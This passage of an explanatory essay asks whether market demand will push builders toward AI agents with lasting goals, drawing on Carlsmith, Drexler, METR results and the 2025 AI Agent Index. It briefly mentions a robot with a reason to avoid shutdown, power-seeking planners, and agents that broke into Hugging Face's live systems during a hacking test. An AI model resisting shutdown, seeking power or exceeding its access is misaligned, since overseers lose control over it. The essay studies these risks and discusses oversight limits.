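The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the incentives more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that make plans to achieve objectives and understand how power over people and resources would help. Builders might choose such systems because they are useful or because the alternatives cost more. They might also build them by accident, if planning develops in a sophisticated system trained for something else.

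Carlsmith illustrates the point about cost with tables. If flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, people will end up with flammable tables even though they would have been just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate a thousand small jobs might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each job, even if none of the jobs requires a planner.

He gives most weight to usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment means using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to a particular result. Dividing the work among tools doesn't necessarily avoid this. A company could replace its chief executive with four systems: one generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one divides the best plan into tasks. The combined system would be trying to raise earnings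 even though none of its parts is.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, and specialised systems may need little understanding of the wider world. People have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task. He thought the lack of capable planners among the AI systems of the time might indicate which kinds of system would be in demand. That evidence no longer holds, because companies began selling agents once models were good enough.

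When a reader asked Byrnes about tool AI in 2021, he made the point about demand more simply: "We want our robots! We want our post-work utopia!" Even if stopping at tools were the right choice for civilisation, he didn't think people could agree on it without conclusive proof that agents would cause a catastrophe.

### What companies had built by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

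METR's original chart gave the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, so a high score doesn't mean that a buyer can leave a model to do a week's work unsupervised. Models are also weaker at work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

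Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. They graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches:

| Kind of agent | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use |

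Businesses can set six of the 30 products to start work in response to events, such as an incoming email, and run without human involvement. The index leaves out products with little autonomy, so it can't show what share of all AI use involves agents. Staufer and colleagues also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62 per cent reported at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from one team's trial to daily use.

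Some products already require fewer approvals. At the end of 2025, coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a new default setting, on three subscription plans, that lets the agent work alone for longer. The company says this setting also catches more dangerous commands. That is plausible, because someone who has already approved 150 commands probably won't read the next one carefully.

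The leading laboratories are also using agents to develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that laboratories make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

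The public knows much less about how safe these products are. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, though some may have run tests without publishing them. Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so a report on the model alone leaves out much of the risk. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had found a similar imbalance a year earlier, with ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

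### Buyers who want limits

Many people still use AI mainly to ask questions, and the large chat assistants usually take one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Four of the agents in the index ask for approval only before risky steps such as logging in or paying, much like the compromise in the office example.

Buyers have good reason to keep some checks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. But a company that keeps a reviewer because its agent makes mistakes may drop the reviewer once the agent improves. Legal liability should last longer as a reason for caution, since a hospital that can be sued over a wrong dose will want a doctor to approve doses even if the machine is usually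 right.

Bengio hopes to use the demand for agents. A company could keep its agents and buy his goal-free predictor as a guardrail. If the predictor took one second to check each step, it would add just over three minutes to the job with 200 steps. Companies are far more likely to accept this than to give up agents, but people would then have to rely on the predictor to judge machines that have goals.

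In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that the economy doesn't need general agents. People value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. GreaterWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Developing new services is itself a service, so a collection of them could eventually do anything a general agent could.

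Drexler uses curing cancer as an example. An agent with only that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. But medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running trials and dividing up budgets, and the law already requires human oversight of some of them. Drexler sees no clear technical advantage in giving the whole task to one agent.

Four years later, Drexler wrote that language models had developed in ways he hadn't expected, but that his overall account still fitted well. It describes how companies sell AI better than how they build it. Customers buy help with particular tasks, but one general model can now do many of them, and the same model can also run an agent with a much broader goal. Drexler didn't think that AI services would stop people from building general agents. So many people dream of building one that he expected somebody to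 succeed "unless actively prevented".

### Tasks that end and goals that last

Nearly all this demand is for machines that carry out assigned tasks. A customer with a broken website wants an agent that keeps working until the site is fixed, perhaps through hundreds of steps, and then stops. The customer gains nothing if the agent still cares about the website a month later, or about its own survival. Drexler similarly argues that economic and military competition don't in themselves require self-directed agents with open-ended goals. Branwen and Carlsmith give good reasons to expect machines that plan, but their arguments don't show that anyone will want machines with lasting drives.

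An assigned task can still cause trouble while it lasts. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to avoid shutdown until it has delivered the coffee. Some customers also want tasks that never end. A business that tells an agent to answer every new email has given it a standing instruction, though each reply is a short job. One reader of Drexler's work described a more worrying case, in which an agent earns money for its owner in any way it can, with little or no supervision. Someone who wants such an agent would find a set of bounded services a poor substitute, because they would have to keep deciding which services to use.

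Even an instruction to make money forever isn't a drive like hunger, because it comes from an owner who can try to withdraw it. Builders might want something closer to a drive in machines that have to look after themselves far from help, as on Mars. They might also want this if curiosity or a need to stay in working order turned out to make machines learn better.

### When one builder is enough

If machines with lasting goals are dangerous, people are safe only if everyone who could build one holds back. Suppose there are 20 such companies and governments, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is:

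0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If 20 builders decide independently, and each has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goals out, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one will include them. In practice, builders also influence one another. A rival's success makes it harder to hold back, while a law that applies to everyone makes it easier.

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would probably ignore research on safe goals as well. He therefore recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reasoning applies to a reckless individual, but it is harder to apply to a market in which established companies openly sell agents.

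The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting tools, but expects that people would build agents anyway. It therefore raises the possibility of speeding up research on agents instead, so that agents arrive before planning and forecasting tools become powerful enough to give them a dangerous head start.

A law against agents would also have to define them. Since the same language model can be a tool or an agent, the law would have to cover how people use it. The definition could start from the criteria for the 2025 index, which include making consequential decisions without constant input from the user, using tools at least three times without help, and being able to change things on a computer. But a ban based on these criteria would cover some of the industry's most prominent products.

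Customers would lose much less under a law aimed at lasting goals. It could allow agents to work on assigned tasks but require a time limit, a spending limit, a record of their actions and a reliable way to stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, but their developers could presumably add one cheaply. Inspectors could enforce these limits without deciding whether a machine has goals. However, the limits wouldn't reveal a goal that training had left in the model, and a builder could move to a country without them unless governments agreed on them internationally.

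Some people in the industry already want governments to coordinate on the speed of AI development, though not on whether AI systems should have goals. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, describes a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower progress, partly because a group of agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Yet the same post reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate, which suggests it thinks one company can do little alone.

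One dangerous agent might not cause a disaster if other people could contain it. Drexler expects that by the time anyone builds a superintelligent agent, others will have equally capable services for planning and security, and far more resources. His prediction is more plausible if those services come first. At present the same models power both tools and agents, so defenders can't count on having better AI than the agent they are trying to stop. They would need more computing power or have to notice the agent early.
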